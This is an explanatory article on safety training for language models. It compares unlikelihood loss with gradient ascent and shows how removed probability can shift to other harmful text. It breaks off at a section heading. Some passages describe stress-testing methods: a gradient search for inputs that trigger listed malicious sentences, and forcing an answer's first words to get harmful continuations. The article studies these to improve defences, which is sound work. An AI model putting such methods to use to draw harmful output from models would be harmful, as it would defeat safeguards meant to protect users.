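# Training language models against harmful completions: unlikelihood losses, negative examples and where the probability goes

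## Harmful probability, sampling and two ways to train against it

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software that runs it picks one piece, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer ends. Safety training changes these probabilities. In the most familiar approach, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, which makes the refusals more probable. In the other, they collect or generate examples of harmful answers and train the model to make each one less probable. Researchers tried this second approach on chatbots between 2019 and 2022, and methods that train models on human preferences now also lower the probability of some answers in a similar way.

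The second approach may not make a model safer, because a harmful answer has many paraphrases and a model that no longer produces one of them may still produce another.

### Tokens, logits and the probability of a completion

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of fifty thousand entries or more. At each position the model computes one number per token, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

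p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

An exponential is always positive, so no token has a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that even unrealistic continuations necessarily receive some probability. Training can therefore make a harmful token very rare but not impossible. The division in the formula makes the probabilities sum to one, so lowering one logit raises the probability of every other token even if no other logit changes.

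A completion is the text a model produces after a prompt. For a prompt x and a completion y of n tokens, its probability is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and all the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly with length. A specific refusal of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. The model may still refuse almost every time, because thousands of slightly different refusals share the probability. Likewise, a model can often give harmful answers even though each exact answer is improbable. One improbable token also makes the whole completion improbable, so a harmful answer can become rare merely because its first word did.

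### Decoding

Decoding is the rule for turning probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt always gets the same answer, apart from the effects of small numerical differences in the hardware. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Temperature divides all logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature above 1 makes them more even. Greedy decoding corresponds to temperature 0.

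*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p. At each step, top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman and colleagues designed it to improve prose, since tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together had enough probability to derail a text. Top-p removes harmful tokens that fall outside the set but makes those inside it somewhat more probable.

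### Harmful probability

The harmful probability for a prompt is the total probability of all completions that a specified judge classifies as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) express this as the probability that a yes-or-no classifier labels an output sampled for a given query as harmful. For harmful requests, their classifier is a language model that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as harmful. They sample outputs at temperature 1.0.

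The exact probability of a harmful completion can be calculated only in very small cases. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) had the small model DistilGPT2 continue "This man is a" by at most two tokens, and counted an output as bad if it contained a token from a hand-picked list, mostly of swear words. The total is the probability that the first token is listed, plus, for every unlisted first token, its probability times the probability that a listed token follows it. Even for two tokens, this took about 50,000 evaluations, so for answers of ordinary length the probability can only be estimated by sampling. Estimation is hard because of the tail, the many completions that are each improbable but can still come up. Angell and colleagues found models that gave almost no harmful answers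 under greedy decoding, but gave at least one to many more queries over 10,000 samples.

The sum also changes when the model does not, partly because it depends on the judge. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two language models sort the same answers into refusal, partial compliance and compliance, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. That much disagreement may be tolerable when a third of the answers are harmful, but not when harmful answers are rare. If the true harmful probability is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred, the estimate comes out about eleven times too high.

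The wording of the prompt can matter far more. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of the question, and the highest estimate among these was 28%. A reduction in harmful probability on one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of a reduction on similar phrasings.

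Decoding settings are the third influence, though their effect is less regular than the formula for temperature suggests. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds grew from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because sampling at higher temperatures produces text too incoherent to answer the request. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared temperatures 0 and 0.7. Their models based on Llama-3.2-1B were on average more harmful at the higher setting, while those based on Mistral-7B showed no discernible difference. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more probable, including both those that begin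 a harmful answer and those that turn one into nonsense.

### Raising a refusal or lowering a harmful completion

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers, token by token. On-policy data are completions sampled from the current model, while off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as human authors or an older model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around this distinction. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, and it is zero only when the two are identical (*Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, 2026). Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before training.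 Rare completions contribute little to the average, so the penalty mainly preserves the model's usual answers and constrains rare ones only weakly.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers: a refusal at 90%, a harmful answer A at 6%, another harmful answer B at 3%, and a harmless change of subject at 1%. Harmful probability is 9%. If refusal training raises the refusal to 95%, only 5% remains for the other three answers, so harmful probability cannot exceed 5%. The training procedure does not determine how that 5% is split among them.

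Suppression would instead use A as a negative example, a completion whose probability training lowers. Suppose A drops to practically zero and its six percentage points move to other answers. If those answers gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, B rises to 3.2%, which is then the total harmful probability. If the refusal gains all six points, the total is 3%. If B gains them all, the total stays at 9%, but someone who measured only A would conclude that training had completely succeeded.

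The probabilities of all possible completions sum to one, so raising the probability of refusal tends to lower that of harmful answers, and lowering the probability of a harmful answer can raise that of refusal. But only a high probability of refusal usefully limits the total probability of harmful answers, which can be at most one minus the probability of refusal for the same prompt and decoding settings. A model can give one particular harmful answer a low probability and still be likely to produce others.

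The objection to relying on refusals comes from the product formula, because training can make a harmful completion rare by lowering only its first few factors. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base versions was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Making the base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. If sampling from a safety-trained model happens to produce an opening that isn't a refusal, the text that follows comes from probabilities that this training has hardly changed.

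Training that lowers the probability of harmful completions can act on those later tokens, since every token of a negative example can enter the loss, the quantity that training minimises. How far into the completion the effect extends depends on the training procedure. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged curriculum with standard preference training. On the paper's measure, mean suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models, was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the curriculum. The measurement covers 200 known unsafe answers, and the probability of other harmful text could have risen or fallen.

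Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, scores them with a reward, then raises the probability of those that score above average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls any update that lowers the likelihood of certain responses a "negative gradient". Supervised fine-tuning on good answers has no negative gradient. Reinforcement learning has one, but it is less effective against rare harmful completions, because it pushes a completion down directly only if the model samples it. The better the model already behaves, the fewer harmful samples it produces. The probability of an unsampled completion falls only indirectly, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues explain, when other completions gain probability or when training against similar text happens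 to generalise.

One response is to keep both objectives and give each its own term. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* because of a flaw they find in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so once the gap is wide, the push to make the preferred answer (here, the refusal) more likely weakens. The loss also contains no explicit penalty on other answers, whose logits may rise as a side effect. They derive this possible rise from the gradient, but whether it happens in a given model has to be measured.

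### A harmful opening at 0.1%

Suppose that after a harmful request, the model has only two possible first tokens. One starts a harmful answer and has probability 0.1%, and the other starts a refusal and has probability 99.9%. For simplicity, assume that every completion starting with the first token is harmful and every completion starting with the second is safe. The probability of a harmful completion at temperature 1 is then also 0.1%.

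| Decoding | Probability of the harmful opening | At least one in 100 draws | At least one in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Temperature 2 | 3.1% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Greedy decoding never picks the harmful opening, however often a user repeats the request. Top-p sampling at 0.95 also excludes it, because the refusal alone has more than 95% of the probability. Without top-p, temperature 1.5 makes the opening roughly ten times as likely, and temperature 2 roughly thirty times. If the software applies temperature before top-p, top-p still excludes the opening at temperature 2, where the refusal has 96.9% of the probability, but stops excluding it at about 2.35, where the refusal falls below 95%.

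If a harmful opening has probability 0.001 at temperature 1, the chance of drawing it at least once in a thousand independent samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A test that samples each prompt once would almost certainly miss that opening. Even a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer per query produces one such answer a day on average if it receives a million queries a day.

Suppose developers now use this harmful answer as a negative example, and the probability of its first token falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. If the refusal receives the difference, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in a thousand draws at temperature 1 is only 1%. But a real vocabulary has thousands of other possible first tokens, and some of them begin the same answer in different words. If one of those receives the difference, the chance is still 63%, and a test that looks only for the original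 answer will miss the reworded version. Training against a harmful completion may therefore reduce the total probability of harmful text, or it may only move that probability to other harmful text.

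## The unlikelihood loss, gradient ascent and the softmax

Developers who want to make a known piece of text less probable mostly choose between two losses. The unlikelihood loss penalises the probability of an unwanted token, while gradient ascent increases the ordinary training loss on the text instead of reducing it. For one unwanted token at one position, both move the probabilities in the same direction and differ only in strength. The strength determines whether training affects rare text at all, and the shared direction can make other harmful text more probable.

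### The unlikelihood loss

Ordinary training minimises −log p for each correct token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This raises the correct token's probability relative to all the others, without targeting any particular mistake. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) added a second term to penalise particular mistakes, in this case repetition rather than harmful text. When a standard model continued Wikipedia passages under greedy decoding, 44.2% of its four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

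For a set C of unwanted tokens at one position, the unlikelihood loss is

L = −Σ log(1 − p(c)), where the sum runs over the tokens c in C.

The loss is zero when every unwanted token has probability zero, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches one. Welleck and colleagues mix it with the ordinary loss, using a weight α:

L = −log p(x) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), where x is the correct next token.

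In the token-level form, the model reads ordinary training text, and C contains every token that has already appeared in the passage except the correct next one, so nobody has to label the negatives. In the sequence-level form, the model writes a 100-token continuation of a 50-token opening, and each token in a repeated run becomes the negative at its position. Despite its name, this form also penalises one token at a time. A penalty on the probability of the whole continuation would do almost nothing, because the probability of any long text is already close to zero.

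Token-level training cut the repeats from 44.2% to 28.3%, and a further 1,500 updates that mixed in the sequence-level form cut them to 5.8%. Perplexity, one divided by the geometric average probability of the correct tokens, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. But repetition comes from a model's most probable tokens, which is why it shows up under greedy decoding. The loss acts very differently at the low-probability end of the distribution, where rare harmful completions lie.

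Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the loss to four chatbot faults: copying from the conversation, repetition, overuse of common words, and contradiction. The contradiction experiment is the closest to safety training, because it needs examples of bad text. Li and colleagues took sentence pairs from a dataset that classes each pair as consistent, neutral or contradictory. They trained the model on the consistent and neutral replies in the ordinary way, and made every token of a contradictory reply a negative at its own position. A developer could treat a harmful completion the same way. The token-level loss against repetition had a correct token at each position as well as negatives, but a contradictory reply provides no correct token, so the loss does not specify what should replace the penalised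 one.

On held-out test pairs, the perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, which means the average probability of their tokens fell from about 8% to 0.4%. The perplexity of neutral replies barely changed, from 36.7 to 39.4. The model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one in 18% of pairs before this training and in 78% afterwards. The effect was smaller in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 35.9 to 63.5. All these figures concern fixed replies from a dataset, so they do not measure how often the model's own replies contradicted something.

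The experiment on common words gives a first hint of where the removed probability goes. Li and colleagues penalised each word according to how much more often the model used it than people did. At the strongest setting, the share of the most frequent words in the model's replies fell from 49.1% to 39.9%, almost exactly the human figure. Words of medium frequency gained the most, rising from 28.2% to 33.9%, past the human 30%. The rarest words had started further below their human share of 10%, but rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%.

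### What each loss does to the logits

Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size is η. In a real model the parameters are the network's weights, which determine the logits. For simplicity, we start by treating the logits at one position as free parameters that training can move directly.

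If a negative token c has probability p_c and any other token j has probability p_j, the softmax formula implies that p_c increases at the rate p_c(1 − p_c) as the logit of c rises, and decreases at the rate p_c·p_j as the logit of j rises. The unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p_c) increases with p_c at the rate 1/(1 − p_c). Multiplying each of the first two rates by this one and reversing the sign gives the unlikelihood updates to the logits.

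Gradient ascent raises the ordinary loss on c, which is the same as minimising log p_c. The derivative of log p_c with respect to p_c is 1/p_c. As before, multiplying this by the derivative of p_c with respect to each logit gives the gradient used in the updates.

| Loss | Change in the logit of c | Change in the logit of each other token j |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | −η·p_c | +η·p_c·p_j/(1 − p_c) |
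| Gradient ascent | −η·(1 − p_c) | +η·p_j |

Multiplying both gradient ascent entries by the odds of the negative token, p_c/(1 − p_c), gives the unlikelihood entries. When the token's probability is 50%, the odds are one and the two losses have equal gradients. At 90% the unlikelihood gradient is nine times as large as the gradient ascent one, and at 0.1% it is about a thousandth as large.

In the earlier example, a harmful opening has probability 0.1% and its only alternative is a refusal. With η = 1, one step of gradient ascent lowers the opening's probability to 0.014%. One step of unlikelihood lowers it to 0.0998%, and halving it would take about 500 steps. The optimisers developers use rescale the gradients, so these counts do not carry over to a real network, but the contrast between the two losses is still large enough to matter. The unlikelihood gradient shrinks as a token becomes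 rare, so the loss does little about completions that turn up once in thousands of samples.

Gradient ascent has the opposite problem. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can always improve, and the push on the negative token's logit approaches its full strength of η as the token's probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the model to suppress a token it would almost never produce.

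The two losses also differ in which tokens of a harmful completion they push down hardest. In a safety-trained model, the first token of such a completion is usually unlikely, but many later tokens are nearly certain given the tokens before them. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the unlikely tokens, including the first. Unlikelihood barely affects the first token and pushes hardest on the nearly certain ones, many of which are ordinary words that would be just as likely in a harmless sentence.

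### Two cases with four tokens

The updates raise the logit of every token except the negative, but some of those tokens can still become less probable. The softmax turns logits into shares of a total, so a token whose logit rises less than the average loses probability.

The table shows the result of one step with η = 1 in two cases. Both use the earlier example of a refusal, two harmful answers A and B, and a harmless change of subject, and assume that the next token decides between them. The negative is A in both cases. In the first, the model is at the start of its answer and will most likely refuse. In the second, it has already produced a harmful opening, so B, another harmful continuation, is the most probable token. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

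| | Refusal | Harmful A | Harmful B | Other | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start of the answer** | 90.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| After gradient ascent | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| After unlikelihood | 90.8% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| **After a harmful opening** | 20.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| After gradient ascent | 14.2% | 1.1% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 82.8% |
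| After unlikelihood | 19.7% | 4.6% | 70.8% | 4.9% | 75.4% |

At the start of the answer, gradient ascent on A suppresses A and also more than halves the probability of B, which it never trained on, because the refusal gains all the probability that A loses and some of B's. After the harmful opening, the same update makes harmful text more likely. B gains 11.7 percentage points, of which 3.9 come from A and 7.8 from the refusal and the harmless alternative.

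A short calculation shows which tokens gain. The change in the logarithm of a token's probability is roughly the change in its own logit minus the average change of all logits, where each logit counts in proportion to its probability. For gradient ascent this comes to

change in log p_j ≈ η·(p_j + p_c − S), where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

S is close to one when a single token has nearly all the probability, and it falls toward zero as the probability spreads over many tokens. Another token gains only if the sum of its probability and the negative's exceeds S. At the start of the answer, S is 0.81. The refusal gains because its probability and A's add up to 0.96, while B loses because its probability and A's add up to only 0.09. After the harmful opening, S is 0.54, and B gains while the refusal loses.

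For unlikelihood, the right-hand side is the same but multiplied by the odds, so the same tokens gain and lose. The probabilities in the unlikelihood rows barely change because this loss has moved them less far, which does not make it the safer choice after a harmful opening. With many small steps, unlikelihood follows the same path as gradient ascent, and by the time A is down to 1.1%, the total harm in the second case is between 83% and 84%. The two losses follow different paths only when something else is involved, such as several negatives, several positions, or a competing loss term.

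### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this transfer the squeezing effect. They proved two parts of it for gradient ascent on one negative in a model with a single softmax. The negative always loses probability, and the most probable of the other outputs always gains.

For free logits, the table of updates shows why. The most probable alternative's logit rises most and only the negative's logit falls, so after the softmax the alternative must gain probability and the negative must lose it. This happens regardless of what the text means. The squeeze makes the model safer if the leading alternative is a refusal, but worse if it is another harmful continuation. In either case, gradient ascent continued for long enough would take the leading alternative towards 100%.

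Ren and Sutherland also describe three tendencies, none of them guaranteed. Probable outputs tend to gain probability, while improbable ones tend to lose it. When one output already has most of the probability, all the others may lose some. The less probable the negative example was to begin with, the more the others tend to lose.

The last tendency matters most for safety, because harmful completions are usually improbable in a model that has already had safety training. Gradient ascent pushes a rare token with nearly full strength, but a rare token has almost no probability to give up, so whatever the leading alternative gains has to come from elsewhere. Suppose that, after the harmful opening, A has a probability of only 0.01%, with the refusal still at 20%, B at 70%, and the remaining 9.99% on the harmless token. One step then takes B from 70% to 79.9%. A had a hundredth of a percentage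 point to lose, so practically the whole gain comes from the safe tokens. (Ren and Sutherland add that the leading output also gains more when the negative is rarer. In this example it gains slightly less than it did when A had 5%, because A passes on almost nothing.)

If the negative is the most probable token, the effect disappears. S cannot exceed the largest probability, so for small steps every other token gains. Suppose A has 70% and B 5%, with the refusal at 20% and the harmless token at 5%. One step of gradient ascent lowers the total harm from 75% to 65.8%, and one step of unlikelihood, which is now the stronger loss, lowers it to 51.8%. This is one argument for on-policy negatives. Text sampled from the current model mostly consists of tokens that the model finds probable, whereas text from another source may consist of tokens that have almost no probability to remove.

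Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, and tracked the log-probabilities of many fixed responses to 500 of the prompts during training. These responses included the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. Because DPO also pushes up the preferred answer's probability, the experiment does not isolate gradient ascent.

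During this stage the log-probabilities of all these responses fell, including those of the preferred answers, an effect studied elsewhere as likelihood displacement. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. In ordinary supervised training, by comparison, the log-probability of the preferred answer itself had risen only from −130 to −90. The model's predictions had become much more concentrated on its most likely tokens, whether or not those tokens formed a good answer. This is good evidence that squeezing happens in real language models. The measurements do not show whether harmful text became more likely, because they track probabilities without classifying the text that gained.

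Their remedy is to train on both the preferred and the rejected answers in the supervised stage, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when the preference stage applies the negative gradient to them. After four passes of preference training, the resulting model's answers beat those of the standard procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. This would be an odd method for safety training, because the model would first have to learn to produce harmful completions, and any that the preference stage failed to remove would be more probable than before.

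### From tokens to whole completions

The argument so far covers one token position, but a completion has hundreds. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to extend it to whole sequences. They study reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, where training tends to improve a model's first attempt more than its results over many attempts. They attribute this to squeezing. They argue that penalising improbable wrong answers moves probability to the answer that greedy decoding already gives, which makes other correct solutions harder to find.

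The proof by Huo and colleagues does not establish this. It lowers the log-probability of one sequence and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. They conclude that nearly every other sequence becomes less probable, but their formula implies the reverse, because rescaling after one sequence has lost probability raises all the others by the same factor. That would be the harmless kind of redistribution, in proportion to existing probabilities. Squeezing requires the additional term in gradient ascent, +η·p_j, which raises probable outputs more than improbable ones.

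The conclusion can still hold, but the argument has to be made one token position at a time. A language model has a set of logits for each possible opening of a completion, rather than one logit for each whole completion. Gradient ascent on a harmful completion therefore updates the logits for the first token, the logits for the second token given the first, and so on. With free logits, the update at the first token affects all completions, and each later update affects only completions that share the same opening.

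The two cases in the table can then occur in the same training step. Suppose the first case describes the start of the answer and the second describes the position straight after opening A. Gradient ascent lowers the chance of opening with A from 6.0% to 1.0%, but raises the chance that an answer with this opening continues harmfully from 75.0% to 82.8%. The probability of both together falls from 4.5% to 0.9%, so a test that samples complete answers would show a clear improvement. But someone who can force the opening, for example by writing the first words of the model's answer, would get harmful continuations more often than before.

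The measurements in *SPS* are only weak evidence of squeezing in reinforcement learning. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average log-probability of the greedy answers rose from −124.3 to −122.4 with a standard reinforcement learning method, and stayed at −124.3 with Huo and colleagues' remedy. That rise is small next to the rise of 50 that Ren and Sutherland found. For the 2025 problems, the paper lists the same value to seven decimal places for three separately trained models, one of them trained with the remedy, so that comparison is hard to trust.

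### When unlikelihood raises the wrong tokens

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, specific to unlikelihood, in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. They divide the vocabulary into the correct token, the negatives and the irrelevant tokens, and argue that the unlikelihood loss promotes irrelevant tokens and may even promote some of the negatives. Both claims are correct about logits, but they hold under narrower conditions than the wording suggests.

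For irrelevant tokens, the claim follows from the updates above. Unlikelihood on its own raises the logit of every token outside the negative set, in proportion to the token's probability. But a token can become less probable even when its logit rises, as the harmless change of subject did, slightly, at the start of the answer in the table.

When the ordinary loss and the unlikelihood loss apply at the same position, the ordinary loss lowers the logits of irrelevant tokens while the unlikelihood loss raises them. According to the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derived, an irrelevant token's logit then rises only if α times the odds of the negative token exceeds one. With α = 1, the negative token must have a probability above 50%. The ordinary loss can't offset the unlikelihood loss in this way when the negative is a harmful completion and no correct token exists for its positions.

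The claim about negatives needs at least two of them at the same position. Each negative lowers its own logit and raises those of the others, because from the point of view of one negative the others are just alternatives. Jiang and colleagues' formula gives the balance. The change in the logit of a negative c is

−η·p_c·(1 − sum of the odds of the other negatives).

If the odds of the other negatives add up to more than one, the bracket is negative and the logit of c rises. This can happen only if the other negatives together have more than half the probability. For example, if two negatives have probabilities of 60% and 10% and a single safe token has 30%, the odds of the first negative are 1.5, so the second one's logit rises. After one step with η = 1, the first negative falls from 60% to 37.3% and the safe token rises to 51.6%, but the second negative also rises, from 10% to 11.1%. The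 total for the two negatives still falls, from 70% to 48.4%.

When each position has only one negative, as when the loss penalises each token of a harmful completion at its own position, the bracket equals one and the negative's logit always falls. Several negatives per position are normal in the token-level loss against repetition, which treats every earlier token of the passage as a negative.

Jiang and colleagues propose a contrastive loss that compares the correct token directly with the negatives. The loss is log(1 + Σ exp(z(c) − z(x))), where x is the correct token and the sum runs over the negative tokens c. It depends only on the gaps between the correct token's logit and those of the negatives, so it gives all other logits zero gradient. The CRINGE loss, proposed for chatbots in the same year, makes a similar comparison but replaces the correct token with one of the model's own likely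 tokens.

In tests with GPT-2 small, greedy continuations repeated 50.9% of their four-token sequences after ordinary training. Token-level unlikelihood reduced this to 33.9%, and adding the sequence-level form reduced it to 14.4%. The contrastive loss, combined with the ordinary loss, reduced it to 0.8%, slightly below the 1.1% in human text. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the sequence-level model had to use a learning rate ten times lower. At the higher rate it repeated less but often produced strings of unrelated words. When people compared continuations with little repetition, they showed no significant preference between unlikelihood and contrastive training.

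Jiang and colleagues found that the sequence-level model, which produced the strings of unrelated words, had become uncertain about its later tokens, with the chosen token only slightly more probable than the rest. Squeezing would have made it more certain. This difference fits the rule about which tokens gain probability. Sequence-level unlikelihood penalises the model's own greedy choices, which are its most probable tokens, and their probability spreads over everything else. Negative training can therefore damage a model either by making it too sure of one alternative when the negatives are improbable, or by spreading probability over nonsense when they are probable.

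### Shared parameters

Treating the logits as free parameters ignores the sharing of weights, which helps negative training. In a real network, the same weights produce the logits for every prompt and position, so an update that lowers the probability of one harmful completion also changes the probabilities of completions that never appeared in training.

Ren and Sutherland describe this with a product of three terms. After a small update on one training example, the change in the model's log-probabilities for another example is approximately

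−η × A × K × G.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls A normalisation, K similarity and G the prediction gap. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, which the table of updates describes. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities must sum to one. K measures how far the two examples depend on the weights in the same way. In the free-logit model, K passes on the whole update to the same position after the same text, and nothing to any other. In a network, K usually passes on part of the update. For instance, a classifier trained on an image of a handwritten 4 also assigns slightly more probability to 4 when given an image of a 9.

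A negative example reverses the sign of the update, so the probabilities of similar completions can fall together. In the preference experiments, the rejected answers fell fastest, and their paraphrases fell too, although the model never trained on them. That fall is weak evidence by itself, because squeezing was lowering the probability of nearly everything at the time. But paraphrases of rejected answers fell faster than paraphrases of preferred ones, which is better evidence. The contradiction experiment of Li and colleagues also supports this, since the contradictory replies that became so improbable came from a test set.

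Shared parameters could therefore help when the leading alternative to harmful A is harmful B. If B is a paraphrase of A, the update on A may lower the probability of both, and the refusal could gain. This depends on whether B loses more probability through its similarity to A than it gains from the softmax shifting probability away from A, and the formulas do not determine which effect is larger in a given model.

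Similarity in the weights also doesn't have to match similarity in meaning. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much their content differed. If the same holds for harmful text, training against negative examples from a single source could lower the probability of harmless answers in the same style and barely affect harmful answers in another style. Ren describes the experiments as limited to medium-sized datasets and models of up to about three billion parameters, and a larger model may group its completions differently.

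## Early chatbot experiments with negative examples

A model's probabilities for a sentence and its paraphrases depend on many of the same weights, so training against one harmful sentence may also make its paraphrases less probable. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tested this by training small chatbots against one list of malicious sentences and measuring the effect on another. They wrote 500 short sentences for each list. The training list included "you are stupid" and "you shut up", and the test list included "you are so stupid" and "can you shut up".

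The chatbots were recurrent networks with a single hidden layer, tiny by present standards. One was trained on technical support chats about Ubuntu, one on telephone conversations (the Switchboard dataset), and one on film subtitles (OpenSubtitles).

### Searching for inputs that trigger a malicious sentence

Under greedy decoding, these models mostly gave bland replies such as "I don't know". They very rarely produced a listed sentence, even in response to inputs constructed to provoke it. He and Glass therefore focused their training on sampled replies.

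For each malicious sentence, a search algorithm looked for the input that made the model most likely to produce that sentence. The algorithm started from a random input and went through it one position at a time. At each position, it used the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement words, tried them all, and kept the best. It went over the input up to five times and restarted from five different random inputs. For the Ubuntu model, the input it found for "you have no money" was a harmless remark about Photoshop and Skype.

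He and Glass counted a sentence as a hit if the model gave its words a high enough probability after the input found for it. The threshold was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of real replies. In the Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles models, every word's log-probability had to exceed this threshold. Few sentences passed that test in the Switchboard model, so for that model only the sentence's average had to exceed the threshold.

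A hit can still be a very improbable reply. For the Ubuntu model, the threshold corresponds to about 1.7% per word. "You are stupid" has three words and an end marker, so it can count as a hit with a probability of one in twelve million. It also stops being a hit if one word falls slightly below the threshold. The hit rate therefore measures the share of listed sentences that pass the threshold, not the total probability of malicious replies.

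For each hit, training alternated between a step of gradient ascent, which lowered the log-probability of the malicious sentence, and a step of ordinary training, which raised the log-probability of a real reply. The ordinary step is an anchor term, a part of the loss that preserves wanted behaviour while training makes the negatives less likely. The steps continued until the sentence was no longer a hit. The procedure went through the list 20 times, with a new search for inputs each time.

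He and Glass derived this method from a broader objective, the probability that a sampled reply is undesirable, averaged over inputs. This is the harmful probability, with harm defined by their criterion. As in reinforcement learning, a one-in-a-million reply would barely affect the gradient of this objective. Their algorithm instead gives full weight to every undesirable reply it finds, so it can train against rare sentences but no longer directly minimises the total probability of bad replies.

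### Results on unseen sentences

The table shows the share of test sentences that were hits. He and Glass also trained a second model to paraphrase the training sentences and added the paraphrases to the list of negatives.

| Negative examples | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| 500 sentences | 2% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| 500 sentences and 500 paraphrases | 1.4% | 5% | 7% |
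| 500 sentences and 2,000 paraphrases | 0% | 2.6% | 6% |

The effect extended to the unseen test list but was weaker there than on the training list. On Switchboard, the hit rate started at about 28% for both lists. Training without paraphrases reduced it to 3.8% on the training list and 13.4% on the test list, about half its starting level. Adding 2,000 paraphrases reduced the rates to 1.3% and 2.6%.

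Many test sentences differ from a training sentence by only a word or two, so these results mainly concern close rewordings. A malicious sentence about something else might have stayed as probable as before or become more probable. The 0% for Ubuntu means only that the search found no successful input, and He and Glass note that a longer search can find slightly more hits.

Training made two of the models only slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Without paraphrases, perplexity on real replies rose from 59.5 to 60.4 for Ubuntu and from 42.8 to 42.9 for Switchboard. For OpenSubtitles it rose from 70.8 to 77.9, but it was 68.8 with 500 paraphrases and 74.1 with 2,000, so part of the change may be variation between training runs. The ten most probable replies to ordinary inputs overlapped by more than 90% before and after training.

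### Damage to common words

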